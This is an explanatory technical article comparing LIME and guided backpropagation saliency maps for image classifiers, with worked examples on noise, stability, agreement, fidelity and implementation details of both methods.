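# LIME and guided backpropagation compared: noise, agreement and stability of saliency maps

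## Saliency maps and what noise, stability and agreement mean

A saliency map is a picture that marks which parts of an input mattered to a machine-learning model's output. Most are heatmaps laid over a photograph, bright where the pixels mattered and dark elsewhere. LIME and guided backpropagation both compute these maps, and people who compare them usually want to know which is less noisy or more stable. "Noisy" and "stable" each have several meanings in this literature, and a method can do well under one meaning and badly under another.

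### From a photograph to a map

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a photograph and returns one score for each class on its list. Take a photograph of a grey heron standing among reeds at the edge of a pond, and a neural network that gives its highest score to the class "heron". That raw score is the logit, written $S_c$ for class $c$. A final step, the softmax, converts all the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

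$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

A class's probability can rise while its logit stays the same, because the logits of other classes fall. If a model with only two classes gives heron a logit of 5 and crane a logit of 4, the softmax gives heron a probability of 0.73. If a change to the image lowers the crane logit to 2, the heron probability rises to 0.95, although the heron logit is still 5. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the logit instead of the probability for this reason.

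The gradient of the logit with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the logit changes when that pixel's value changes slightly and every other pixel stays the same. With a gradient of 0.4, raising the pixel by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.004. In a linear classifier, $S_c = w \cdot x + b$, the gradient is the weight $w$, and it holds for changes of any size. Deep networks are far from linear, so Simonyan and colleagues approximate the logit with a linear function only near the given photograph, and rank the pixels by the size of the gradient there. The gradient is a much less reliable guide to the effect of a large change, such as painting over the heron's beak. Where the logit has levelled off, the gradient can be close to zero even though removing the pixel would change the logit.

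Much of the non-linearity comes from the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$. To compute gradients for the pixels, software works backwards through the layers from the logit, which is called backpropagation. At each ReLU, the ordinary rule keeps the backward signal if the forward input was positive and sets it to zero otherwise. In a worked example from the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, a unit with an input of 1 passes its backward signal of 0.4 unchanged, while a unit with an input of −10 sets its signal to zero. Guided backpropagation differs from the plain gradient by applying a stricter rule at each ReLU.

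An attribution map gives each pixel, region or feature a number for how much it contributed to the model's output. It is also called a saliency map or heatmap. Some maps keep the sign, which shows whether a pixel counted for or against a class such as "heron", and others keep only the magnitude. A colour photograph has three gradients per pixel, one for each channel, and Simonyan and colleagues take the largest magnitude of the three.

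Their gradient map, from 2013, needs a single backward pass. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced guided backpropagation while studying networks without pooling layers, because an earlier visualisation method gave no sharp pictures for the higher layers of these networks. They wanted to see which part of an image most activates a chosen unit, and they acknowledged that their backward pass computes "an imputed version" of the gradient. The Gradient's *A Visual History of Interpretation for Image Recognition* presents the method as a fix for noisy gradient maps, which is a simpler account than the original paper gives. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME to explain any classifier, of text as well as images, so it needs no access to the network's layers. It fits a simple linear model to the classifier's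 outputs on copies of the photograph with some patches greyed out. These outputs are class probabilities, so a LIME map and a gradient map of "the prediction" may concern two different numbers.

### Five questions about a map

The terms noise, stability and agreement refer to at least five different questions that someone might ask when deciding whether to rely on an attribution map for the heron photograph.

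*Spatial noise* is rapid variation between neighbouring pixels of one map that does not reflect their importance. The heron's back is a plain grey, yet the map alternates between bright and dark across it. *Saliency Maps* gives a common explanation, which is that training rewards correct classification but does nothing to keep the gradients smooth, so the derivative fluctuates greatly at small scales. Noise cannot be identified from the map alone, because the network may depend on the fine texture of feathers, in which case some of the speckle reflects the pixels' importance.

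*Run-to-run stability* is how little a map changes when the explanation method is run again on the same model and input with a different random seed. An unstable map of a heron photograph might rank the beak first in one run and the reeds first in the next. LIME's maps can vary in this way because it draws its altered copies of the input at random. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this sampling noise, since copies close to the original get more weight in the fit. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook the uncertainty in the fitting. Guided backpropagation has no random step, so on a fixed network it produces the same map every time, apart from rounding differences, even if that map is worthless.

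*Input stability* is how little a map changes when the input changes slightly. Someone saves the photograph again at a marginally lower quality, the classifier still returns "heron" with nearly the same score, and the bright area jumps from the neck to the water. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, put a number on this, which they call max-sensitivity. For a model $f$, an input $x$ and an explanation method $\Phi$, it is the largest change in the map over all inputs $y$ within a distance $r$ of $x$:

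$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max} = \max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|\Phi(f, y) - \Phi(f, x)\|$$

In practice, the maximum is estimated by sampling nearby inputs at random. The formula doesn't require the classifier's output to stay the same across those inputs, so a high value may result from changes in that output. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, includes this condition in a property called continuity, which means that small changes to the input should leave the explanation much the same when the model's response is nearly identical.

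*Agreement across sampled explanations* is how similar the maps are when one method explains one input for several versions of a model. For example, suppose an ensemble of five networks, which share a design and a training set but start from different random weights, all classify an image as "heron". Four of the maps mark the bird, and the fifth marks the reeds. Monte Carlo dropout instead gets several versions from one network by switching off random units at each prediction. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks*, summarize the maps with each pixel's mean, standard deviation and coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. A high CV means that the maps differ a lot at that pixel relative to its average importance.

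*Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* (2024) interprets a low standard deviation as robustness and a high one as a sign of a low-quality or unclear explanation. The second interpretation seems too quick, because five networks may have learned different ways of recognising a heron, and a good method should then produce different maps. Agreement between networks is also easy to confuse with run-to-run stability, because both involve comparing several maps of one photograph. Tests of agreement vary the network, while tests of stability measure the randomness of the explanation method. With LIME, both sources of randomness are present if each network in the ensemble also gets a new seed. Only repeated runs on a single network can then show how much of the spread comes from LIME itself.

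*Between-method agreement* is how similar the LIME map and the guided backpropagation map are for the same model and input. The guided backpropagation map might trace the heron's outline and the edges of its feathers, while the LIME map highlights a block of neck and a patch of pond. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) named this kind of conflict, and *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) restates the concern that practitioners facing two conflicting explanations have little concrete evidence for which to trust, if either. Some of the conflict may be only apparent, because the backward signal concerns small changes to single pixels, LIME concerns the greying-out of whole patches, and a network can react differently to the two. Agreement doesn't show that either map is correct, since two methods with the same flaw can agree.

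Papers use these terms in different ways. In the review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, "consistency" mainly concerns whether a method is deterministic, but it also covers a proposal about networks with the same design and different training seeds, which is a separate matter. The meaning of "coherence" varies more. In the same review it means fit with background knowledge and beliefs. *EXCODER* (2026), a paper on time series classification that adopts the review's list of properties, assesses coherence through agreement between explanation methods. *SmoothGrad* (2017), which averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image, uses "visual coherence" to describe how clean a single map looks.

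| Term | What differs between the maps | Related names elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial noise | Nothing: there is one map | Lack of visual coherence (*SmoothGrad*) |
| Run-to-run stability | The random seed of the explanation method | Part of consistency (*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*) |
| Input stability | The photograph, slightly | Max-sensitivity (Yeh and colleagues); continuity (*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*) |
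| Agreement across sampled explanations | The version of the model | Explanation uncertainty (Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro) |
| Between-method agreement | The explanation method | Coherence (*EXCODER*) |

### Why a stable map can still be wrong

Fidelity is how well a map reflects what the model's output depends on. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that an explanation must be locally faithful to be meaningful, which means it must correspond to how the model behaves near the input. None of the five properties above measures fidelity, as the example of an edge detector shows.

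An edge detector is a classical image-processing tool that highlights sharp transitions in a picture. Its only input is the picture, so its output depends on neither the model nor the training data, as Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) point out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Suppose someone offers this output as an explanation of the heron prediction. The lines are clean, a second run gives an identical result, and a slight change in brightness hardly moves the lines. Replacing the network changes nothing, so the standard deviation across an ensemble is zero at every pixel. A second edge detector will largely agree with the first. Yet the output would still outline the bird if the network recognised herons by the water around them. A viewer who expects the bird to matter will probably find it convincing, and Adebayo and colleagues warn of confirmation bias in this situation.

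Yeh and colleagues make the same point with an even emptier map, one that has the same values for every possible input. Its max-sensitivity is zero, the best possible score. They therefore pair sensitivity with a second measure, infidelity, which does involve the model's behaviour:

$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(I^{T}\Phi(f,x) - \left(f(x) - f(x - I)\right)\right)^2\right]$$

Here $I$ is a random perturbation large enough to matter, such as removing part of the image. The first term is the drop in output that the map implies for that perturbation, and the second is the actual drop. Infidelity is the average squared difference between them.

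A model with two pixels shows how infidelity and max-sensitivity can differ. Let $f(x) = 3x_1$, so that the second pixel has no effect, set both pixels to 1, and remove one or the other with equal probability. The true drops are 3 and 0. The map (3, 0) implies exactly those drops, so its infidelity is zero. The map (1, 1) implies a drop of 1 each time, which gives squared errors of 4 and 1 and an infidelity of 2.5. If each method returns its map unchanged for every input, both have a max-sensitivity of zero, so this measure does not distinguish the right map from the wrong one.

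Stability does matter to fidelity, though. Yeh and colleagues show that if a map is much more sensitive than the model's own output around some input, its infidelity must be large somewhere nearby. Instability therefore counts against a map when the model's output is steady, but counts for less when the output changes sharply, because a faithful map may have to change with it. What counts as a good score still depends on the choice of perturbation. As *Saliency Maps* stresses, there is no ground truth for these explanations, so no map can be checked against a correct one.

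This suggests an order for comparing the two methods. The first step is to produce a guided backpropagation map and then a LIME map for the same photograph and class. Guided backpropagation gives a number per pixel and LIME gives a weight per patch, so the second step is to put both on one scale and measure how far they agree. The next steps are to examine the noise within each map, test the maps under repeated runs and small disturbances of the photograph, and then sample explanations across several versions of the network. An edge detector could do well in all of these tests, so the step after them is to disrupt what the network has learned and see whether the maps change. A head-to-head comparison of LIME and guided backpropagation, on numerical scores and with human users, is best read with that result in mind.

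## Computing a guided backpropagation map

At each ReLU, guided backpropagation (GBP) discards some of the backward signal that the true gradient would keep. This makes the maps look clean, but it is also the reason for most doubts about what they mean.

### The procedure

In the forward pass, the network computes its logits for the heron photograph, and the software stores the input to every ReLU because the backward pass needs its sign. The user then chooses a logit, usually that of the top class, heron. Choosing crane instead shows what in the picture counts towards that class. The software sets the starting signal to 1 at the chosen logit and to 0 at the others.

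The signal then travels back layer by layer. At a convolutional or fully connected layer, each unit below receives a weighted sum of the signals from the units it feeds. At a max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value in each small window, the signal goes to the position that held the maximum. Both steps are the same as for the plain gradient, and only the ReLUs follow the guided rule. The last step reduces the three colour channels at each pixel to one number.

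The computation is deterministic when the weights and photograph are fixed, and it takes one forward and one backward pass. The map varies between runs only if the user adds randomness, for example by smoothing the map over noisy copies of the photograph, or if the network is random, as with the Monte Carlo dropout in *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty*. A user who forgets to switch off dropout will get the same variation and could mistake it for instability in GBP.

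### The rule at each ReLU

Write $f_l$ for the input to a ReLU and $R_{l+1}$ for the signal that reaches it from above. GBP passes down

$$R_l = (f_l > 0)\,(R_{l+1} > 0)\,R_{l+1}$$

where each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The first condition holds if the unit was active on this photograph. The second holds if the signal from above is positive, which roughly means that more activity in this unit would raise the chosen logit.

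The plain gradient applies only the first condition, while the deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, applies only the second. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) used deconvnets to trace a unit's activity back to the pixels by running the network's filtering and pooling in reverse. Because pooling discards positions, the method stores the location of each maximum in "switches" and uses them to put the values back in place. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this reverse pass matches ordinary backpropagation everywhere except at the ReLUs.

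| Input to the ReLU | Signal from above | Plain gradient passes | Deconvnet passes | GBP passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| −1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Springenberg and colleagues dropped the negative signals because these come from neurons that lower the activity of the unit they wanted to visualise. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), which uses a variant of GBP, states that a pixel stands out only if some path connects it to the output through active units, with a positive derivative at every step, so the map has many more zeros than the gradient. This is only approximately right for the standard rule, because the rule applies to the total signal at a unit, and a path with a negative weight can still contribute if the total stays positive.

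### A network with two inputs

A network small enough to compute by hand shows what the rule removes. It has two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2$$

At $x = (2, 1)$, the hidden units are $h_1 = 3$ and $h_2 = 1$, so both are active and $y = 1$. The backward signal is 1 at $h_1$ and −2 at $h_2$. The plain gradient uses both signals. It is $1 \cdot 1 + (-2) \cdot 1 = -1$ for $x_1$ and $1 \cdot 1 + (-2) \cdot (-1) = 3$ for $x_2$, so the map is (−1, 3). GBP sets the −2 at $h_2$ to zero, which leaves only the signal through $h_1$ and gives the map (1, 1).

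The gradient correctly describes the effect of small changes. Raising only $x_1$ to 2.1 lowers $y$ to 0.9, and raising only $x_2$ to 1.1 increases $y$ to 1.3. Anyone who reads the GBP map as a gradient will get the direction wrong for $x_1$ and will think the two inputs matter equally. The size of the dropped weight doesn't affect the GBP map. With $y = h_1 - 100h_2$, the gradient becomes (−99, 101), but GBP still gives (1, 1).

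Unlike gradients, GBP maps are also not additive. Suppose the network has a second output, $y' = 2h_2$. Its GBP map is (2, −2), which can include a negative value because there is no ReLU between the first layer's weights and the pixels. The sum $y + y'$ is $h_1$, whose GBP map is (1, 1), but adding the maps of $y$ and $y'$ gives (3, −1). Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, trace this to the extra ReLU on the backward signal, which makes the backward pass non-linear. Subtracting a crane map from a heron map is therefore not the same as computing the GBP map of the difference between the two logits.

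GBP can even assign zero attribution to a pixel that affects the output. For example, with $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, raising $x$ from 0 to 0.5 raises the output from 0 to 0.5 by reducing the activation of a ReLU that is subtracted from the output. The backward signal at that ReLU is negative, so GBP blocks it, and the attribution at $x = 0.5$ is zero. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, lists this kind of failure as a weakness of GBP. The method violates the sensitivity axiom, which requires an input to get a non-zero attribution if changing it alone, from some baseline value, changes the output.

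### Why the maps look sharp

The same survey lists relatively high resolution as the main strength of GBP and the deconvnet. Springenberg and colleagues had earlier got poor results from the deconvnet on their network without pooling, which gave it no switches to use. They suggested that in GBP the pattern of active ReLUs replaces the switches, since it also makes the backward pass depend on the particular photograph.

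To compare the methods, Springenberg and colleagues replaced the strides in their trained network with max-pooling, so that the deconvnet would have switches to use. GBP worked equally well with and without the switches, while the deconvnet failed completely without them. They acknowledged that the comparison was a little unfair to the deconvnet, because this network had never trained with pooling. They therefore repeated it on a network trained with pooling, and GBP again gave the cleaner pictures. They judged the results of both comparisons by eye, which gives little evidence of whether the pictures show what the network used.

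Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, argue that the pictures look good because GBP partly reconstructs the photograph. They prove a version of this for a very simple network, which has one convolutional layer with $N$ filters, a ReLU, and a fully connected layer that produces the logits. If $w_i$ is a filter, $y_j$ a patch of the image and $V_{ij,k}$ the weight from that filter at that patch to logit $k$, the logit is

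$$f_k(x) = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} V_{ij,k}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot y_j)$$

and the GBP map, up to a scaling factor, is

$$s_k(x) \propto \sum_j D_j^T \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(V_{ij,k})\; w_i\; \mathbb{1}(w_i \cdot y_j > 0)$$

Here $D_j^T$ puts a patch back in its place in the image. At each patch, the map is a weighted sum of the filters that responded to it, excluding filters with a negative weight to the logit.

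Now let all the weights be random draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $c$. The filters point in every direction, but the ones that respond to a given patch all lean towards it. When there are many of them, their sideways components cancel and the average points along the patch:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[w_i\,\mathbb{1}(w_i \cdot y_j > 0)\right] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y_j}{\|y_j\|}$$

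The weights $\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{ij,k})$ are never negative and have the same average for every class, so they change only the overall scale. Each patch of the map is therefore roughly a copy of the same patch of the photograph, so $s_k(x) \approx x$ whichever logit the user picks.

GBP needs both conditions in its rule to recover the image. The plain gradient keeps the negative $V_{ij,k}$, which cancel the positive ones on average and leave something close to random noise. The deconvnet has no forward condition, so it also includes filters that point away from the patch, and in this network it gives noise too. Adding max-pooling restores most of the forward condition, and the deconvnet then recovers the image, though less exactly than GBP.

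Besides random weights, the theorem assumes many filters relative to their size. For filters of 3 × 3 pixels and three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that at most about a thousand are needed to keep the error below 0.1. The theorem also assumes that the patches have equal norms, and it does not account for the image's borders. Where the norms differ, the formula divides each patch by its own norm, so faint patches come out stronger than they are in the photograph.

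Filter size depends on the network's architecture. In a fully connected network, every hidden unit takes the whole image as input, so the filter for a 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 numbers. The network would need an enormous number of hidden units for the averaging to work. When Nie and colleagues ran GBP on random networks, a convolutional network with 256 filters produced a recognisable cat, while a fully connected one with 4,096 hidden units produced noise. Even a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units, run on a smaller version of the image, did worse than a convolutional layer with 64 filters.

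### How far the theory covers trained networks

A second result extends the argument to deep random networks, again by approximation, but does not cover trained ones. For trained networks, Nie and colleagues offer a looser argument that GBP recovers only part of the image. Trained filters in the first layer mostly detect edges, so patches without edges activate few of them and drop out of the map, and later convolutional layers remove more. This would explain why a GBP map of a heron shows its outline and feathers but little of the sky.

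The second part is meant to explain why the map hardly depends on the class. Nie and colleagues compared the weights going into two randomly chosen units of the first fully connected layer in a trained VGG-16 network, and found that their histograms looked very similar. They infer that the backward signal from any unit in that layer produces almost the same picture. This seems to be the weakest step, because a histogram doesn't show where the weights are, and two units with identical histograms can have their large weights in quite different places.

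Experiments give the conclusion better support. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, Nie and colleagues computed maps for two random logits and measured the distance between the maps. The distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for GBP, in both the trained and the random VGG-16. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed greatly, while the GBP map barely changed. GBP would therefore score well on input stability alone, even though the network's classification had changed.

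Sixt and colleagues found the same insensitivity with another measure. On 200 ImageNet images, they compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random one, using structural similarity, a score that equals 1 for identical pictures. GBP was among the methods that scored very close to 1. They suggest that this went unnoticed for so long partly because the standard datasets have one kind of object per image, so nobody saw a map for one class highlight an object from another.

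The rule alone does not make GBP maps insensitive to the class, since the outputs $y$ and $y'$ of the two-input network have different maps. The insensitivity appears in large networks, probably because summing over many units averages out the differences between classes. It may not be as strong in a small network or one with few classes. Checking this takes one more backward pass, to compute the map for a second logit.

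GBP maps carry some information about a trained network's filters because, by Nie and colleagues' own account, the trained convolutional layers determine which patches survive. Their claim that GBP is in principle unrelated to the network's decisions is therefore too strong for trained networks. In their comparison, GBP maps looked very similar at first glance to the output of a simple edge detector, but GBP had also filtered out some of the background. The sharp detail in the maps comes largely from the photograph, so it is poor evidence that the network relied on that detail. A later section covers tests that randomise the network's weights, which address this more directly.

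### Colour channels, signs and clipping

The GBP rule doesn't specify the last steps of making a map, so two people can run the same GBP code and get different maps. Simonyan and colleagues reduce the colour channels to the largest magnitude, whereas Sixt and colleagues describe summing the absolute values as the usual practice for gradients. This choice can reverse the ranking of two pixels. A pixel with channel values (0.5, 0, 0) ranks above one with (0.3, 0.3, −0.3) under the first method, by 0.5 to 0.3, but below it under the second, by 0.5 to 0.9.

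A similar choice is whether to keep the signs of the map's values. The map (2, −2) from the two-input network becomes (2, 2) with absolute values and (2, 0) with negative values set to zero. Absolute values show where the signal is strong, while signed values are better suited to comparisons with methods such as LIME, whose weights have signs. But a negative GBP value is hard to interpret as evidence against the class, because the rule has already removed negative signals at every ReLU during the backward pass.

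Display code then changes the numbers again. The code in *Appendix*, a set of teaching notes, standardises the map, adds some brightness and clamps the result to a fixed range. Standardising removes the overall scale, so a map with tiny values looks as vivid as one with large values. Clamping makes all values beyond the limit equal. These steps are fine for viewing a map, but any measure of noise or agreement should use the values from before them.

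### ReLUs that the code misses

GBP software has to intercept the backward pass at every ReLU, and it can fail to do so without an error message. PyTorch, a deep-learning framework, lets a programmer write a ReLU either as a module, which is a named part of the network, or as a function call. Captum, a library of attribution methods for PyTorch, comes with a warning that its GBP code overrides gradients only at modules, so a ReLU written as a function call keeps its ordinary gradient. If that happened to $h_2$ in the two-input network, the code would incorrectly return (−1, 3) as the guided backpropagation map.

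MONAI, a library for medical imaging, temporarily replaces the ReLUs with its own version. It finds them by looking for "relu" in the module names, so it would miss a ReLU that the programmer named "activation". ReLUs that overwrite their input to save memory can also cause problems. A forum post, *Getting this warning; Output 0 of BackwardHookFunctionBackward is a view*, quotes a warning from an older version of PyTorch that overwriting the input can override the custom backward step and lead to incorrect gradients.

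Libraries can also differ in how they treat a ReLU input of exactly zero. TorchRay, another PyTorch library, blocks the signal where the input is below zero, so a positive signal passes at exactly zero, where the rule above would stop it. This is unlikely to matter much, because exact zeros are probably rare in a trained network.

If the GBP map is identical to the plain gradient map, the code has probably not intercepted any ReLUs. A partial failure is harder to see because the map will look somewhat cleaner than the gradient and somewhat noisier than proper GBP. Comparing the number of intercepted ReLUs with the number in the network's design is therefore safer than judging by the map's appearance. Missed ReLUs are the first thing to rule out when GBP looks surprisingly noisy in a comparison.

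### Networks with other activations

The GBP rule assumes that a unit is either on or off, and many newer networks have no such units. Transformers commonly use GELU, which multiplies its input by a smooth gate:

$$\mathrm{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The gate is nearly 0 for very negative inputs and nearly 1 for large positive ones, but in between it lets part of the input through. Swish, a similar function, uses a sigmoid as its gate.

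Different ways of adapting the rule give different results. Suppose a GELU unit has the input −1 and receives a signal of 1 from above. Keeping the on-or-off condition gives 0. Multiplying by the gate gives 0.16. Multiplying by the true derivative, $\Phi(z) + z\,\Phi'(z)$, gives −0.08, because GELU slopes slightly downwards at that point. The order of the steps also matters, which it doesn't with a ReLU. With a signal of −2, removing negative values before multiplying by the derivative gives 0, but removing them afterwards gives 0.17, because the product of two negative numbers is positive.

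No standard version of GBP for GELU seems to have emerged. *DAVE* (2026), an attribution method for vision transformers, writes GELU and Swish as an input times a gate, which resembles the second option, but it does not apply GBP's condition on the backward signal. A paper that reports GBP results for a transformer therefore needs to state which rule it used. If the code intercepts only ReLU modules and the network has none, the result is most likely the plain gradient.

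A transformer's attention layers also pose a problem for GBP. They multiply signals together and combine information from distant parts of the image, and the GBP rule covers neither operation. Nie and colleagues also attribute the sharpness of GBP maps to small local filters, and attention is not local. Even with a sensible rule for GELU, there is little reason to expect a transformer to produce the same crisp outlines, or to assume that results about GBP on convolutional networks carry over.

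## Computing a LIME map

LIME replaces parts of the heron photograph at random, records the network's output for each altered copy, and uses those outputs to estimate how much each part contributes. The user chooses what counts as a part and what replaces it, and both choices affect the map.

### From patches to coefficients

The software first cuts the photograph into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. The default algorithm, quickshift, treats every pixel as a point with three colour and two position coordinates, and clusters these points. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) reports about 60 patches per image on average in its tests.

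Next, the software makes the altered copies. For each copy, it independently keeps or switches off each patch with equal probability and records the results as a vector $z$, with 1 for a kept patch and 0 for a switched-off one. It fills each switched-off patch with a single colour, by default the patch's mean colour, so a patch of streaked grey feathers becomes plain grey. The network then classifies every copy, and the software stores the probability of "heron" for each.

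The last step fits a linear model that predicts the stored probabilities from the switches alone. A patch's coefficient estimates how much the heron probability rises when the patch is present, and colouring each patch by its coefficient gives the attribution map. By default, the copy of the official code on uithub displays only the five patches with the largest positive coefficients. A comparison with GBP needs all the coefficients, including the negative ones.

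### The fit and its default settings

For $n$ copies $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ with switches $z_1, \ldots, z_n$, LIME finds the intercept $\beta_0$ and the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \left(f(x_i) - \beta_0 - \beta^{T} z_i\right)^2 + \lambda \|\beta\|^2$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the network's output for copy $i$, and $\pi_i$ is a proximity weight, which is larger for copies closer to the original. The second term penalizes large coefficients, which makes this a ridge regression. By default $n$ is 1,000 and $\lambda$ is 1. Garreau and Mardaoui consider the penalty small enough to ignore in their analysis when there are about 100 patches or fewer.

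The proximity weight depends only on the share of patches that are off. If $s$ of the $d$ patches are off, the cosine distance between the copy's switches and the original's is $1 - \sqrt{1 - s/d}$, and the weight is

$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{\left(1 - \sqrt{1 - s/d}\right)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

The kernel width $\nu$ is 0.25 by default. In a photograph with 60 patches, a copy with one patch off has a weight above 0.999, a copy with half of them off has 0.50, and a copy with three quarters off has 0.14.

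These weights make LIME less local than its name suggests. Each patch has an even chance of being off, so about 99% of the copies of that photograph lack between 20 and 40 of the 60 patches. Apart from the original, which the code includes as the first row of the data, the fit has almost no examples that resemble the photograph. Tan, Tian and Li (2023) make the same criticism in *GLIME*. On ImageNet, they find that the typical distance between a copy and the original is about 0.7 times the original's norm.

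Tan and colleagues also argue that most copies have weights close to zero, so the penalty dominates the fit. But their formula for the weight uses the number of removed patches instead of the cosine distance. With a width of 0.25, removing a single patch reduces the weight to about $10^{-7}$. The cosine formula gives 0.0003 even when every patch is removed, so this part of their argument doesn't apply to the official defaults.

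The official code also returns $R^2$, the share of the variation in the outputs that the linear model accounts for. Tan and colleagues show a photograph for which $R^2$ is close to zero. In such a case, the coefficients still summarise average effects, but together they barely predict the network's output for a given perturbed copy of the image. Few people looking at the map will know this unless $R^2$ appears next to it.

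The user's limit on the number of patches in the linear model can also change the coefficients. If the limit is six or fewer, the code picks patches one at a time, by how much each improves the fit, and then refits the model with only those. If the limit is higher, the code fits all the patches once, keeps those with the largest coefficients, and refits.

Other LIME packages have different default settings. DIANNA's *lime_image*, a wrapper around the official code, draws 5,000 copies and sets the kernel width to 25. If it keeps the cosine distance, which is never more than 1, every copy gets a weight above 0.999 and the proximity weighting has almost no effect. DEEL's *Lime*, a documentation page for the Xplique library, lists 150 copies, a Euclidean distance, a width of 45 and a penalty of 2. "LIME with default settings" is therefore an incomplete description unless the paper also names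 the package.

### LIME on the two-input network

The network from the previous section, $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, has only two inputs, so we can list every possible copy of $x = (2, 1)$. Each input is its own patch, and turning a patch off sets it to zero.

| Switches | Input | Output | Default proximity weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (2, 0) | −2 | 0.50 |
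| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.50 |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.0003 |

Suppose first that all four copies count equally and there is no penalty. Each coefficient is then the average output with the input on, minus the average with it off. For $x_1$ this is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1, and for $x_2$ it is 1 − (−1) = 2, so the LIME map is (−1, 2). The intercept is −0.5, and the linear model is off by 0.5 on each of the four outputs. It can't fit them more closely because the effect of one input depends on the other. Switching off $x_2$ lowers the output by 3 when $x_1$ is on, but only by 1 when $x_1$ is off. The coefficient of 2 is the average of these two drops.

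With the default weights and no penalty, the map is very close to (0, 3). The copy with both inputs off now has almost no weight in the fit, which leaves three copies for three unknowns, and the fit reproduces them almost exactly. Each coefficient becomes the effect of removing only that input from the original. The proximity weights work as intended here only because a network with two inputs has so few possible copies. With 60 patches, copies with a single patch off almost never occur, so the coefficients are averages over heavily altered pictures.

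The plain gradient at this point was (−1, 3) and the GBP map was (1, 1). Both LIME maps rank $x_2$ above $x_1$, as the gradient does, whereas GBP gives them equal values. But LIME measures the effect of removing an input, while the gradient of −1 for $x_1$ describes only small changes. As $x_1$ falls from 2 to 1, the output rises from 1 to 2, and as $x_1$ falls from 1 to 0, the output returns to 1. Removing $x_1$ therefore has no net effect, so LIME with default weights gives it a coefficient of about zero.

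LIME can also detect an effect where the gradient is zero. The function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ is flat above $x = 1$, so its gradient and GBP map are both zero at $x = 2$. Setting the input to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, and an unpenalised LIME fit gives the input a coefficient of 1. Which result is more useful depends on whether the user wants to know about small changes to the photograph or the removal of whole regions.

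### What the coefficients converge to

Although LIME draws its copies at random, Garreau and Mardaoui prove that, without the penalty, the coefficients settle around a fixed vector as the number of copies grows. For an output between 0 and 1, the coefficients lie within $\epsilon$ of that vector with probability at least $1 - \eta$ once

$$n \gtrsim \epsilon^{-2}\, d^7\, e^{4/\nu^2} \log\frac{8d}{\eta}$$

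where the symbol $\gtrsim$ hides a constant factor. This is a result about run-to-run stability, and it gives no practical guide to how many copies are enough. For 60 patches and a kernel width of 0.25, the factor $d^7 e^{4/\nu^2}$ alone is about $10^{40}$. Garreau and Mardaoui acknowledge that the bound is poor when there are many patches or the kernel is narrow. How much real runs with 1,000 copies differ is a matter for experiment, which a later section covers.

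The more useful part of their analysis is an explicit formula for the fixed vector. It is complicated for a general kernel width, but it simplifies when the kernel is so wide that all copies count equally:

$$\beta_j = 2\left(\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f(x)]\right)$$

Because each patch is on in half of the copies, this equals the average output with patch $j$ on minus the average with it off. The map (−1, 2) above is an example. The copies use a particular segmentation and fill, and changing either one changes the vector that LIME converges to. Drawing more copies reduces the random error but not the effect of those choices.

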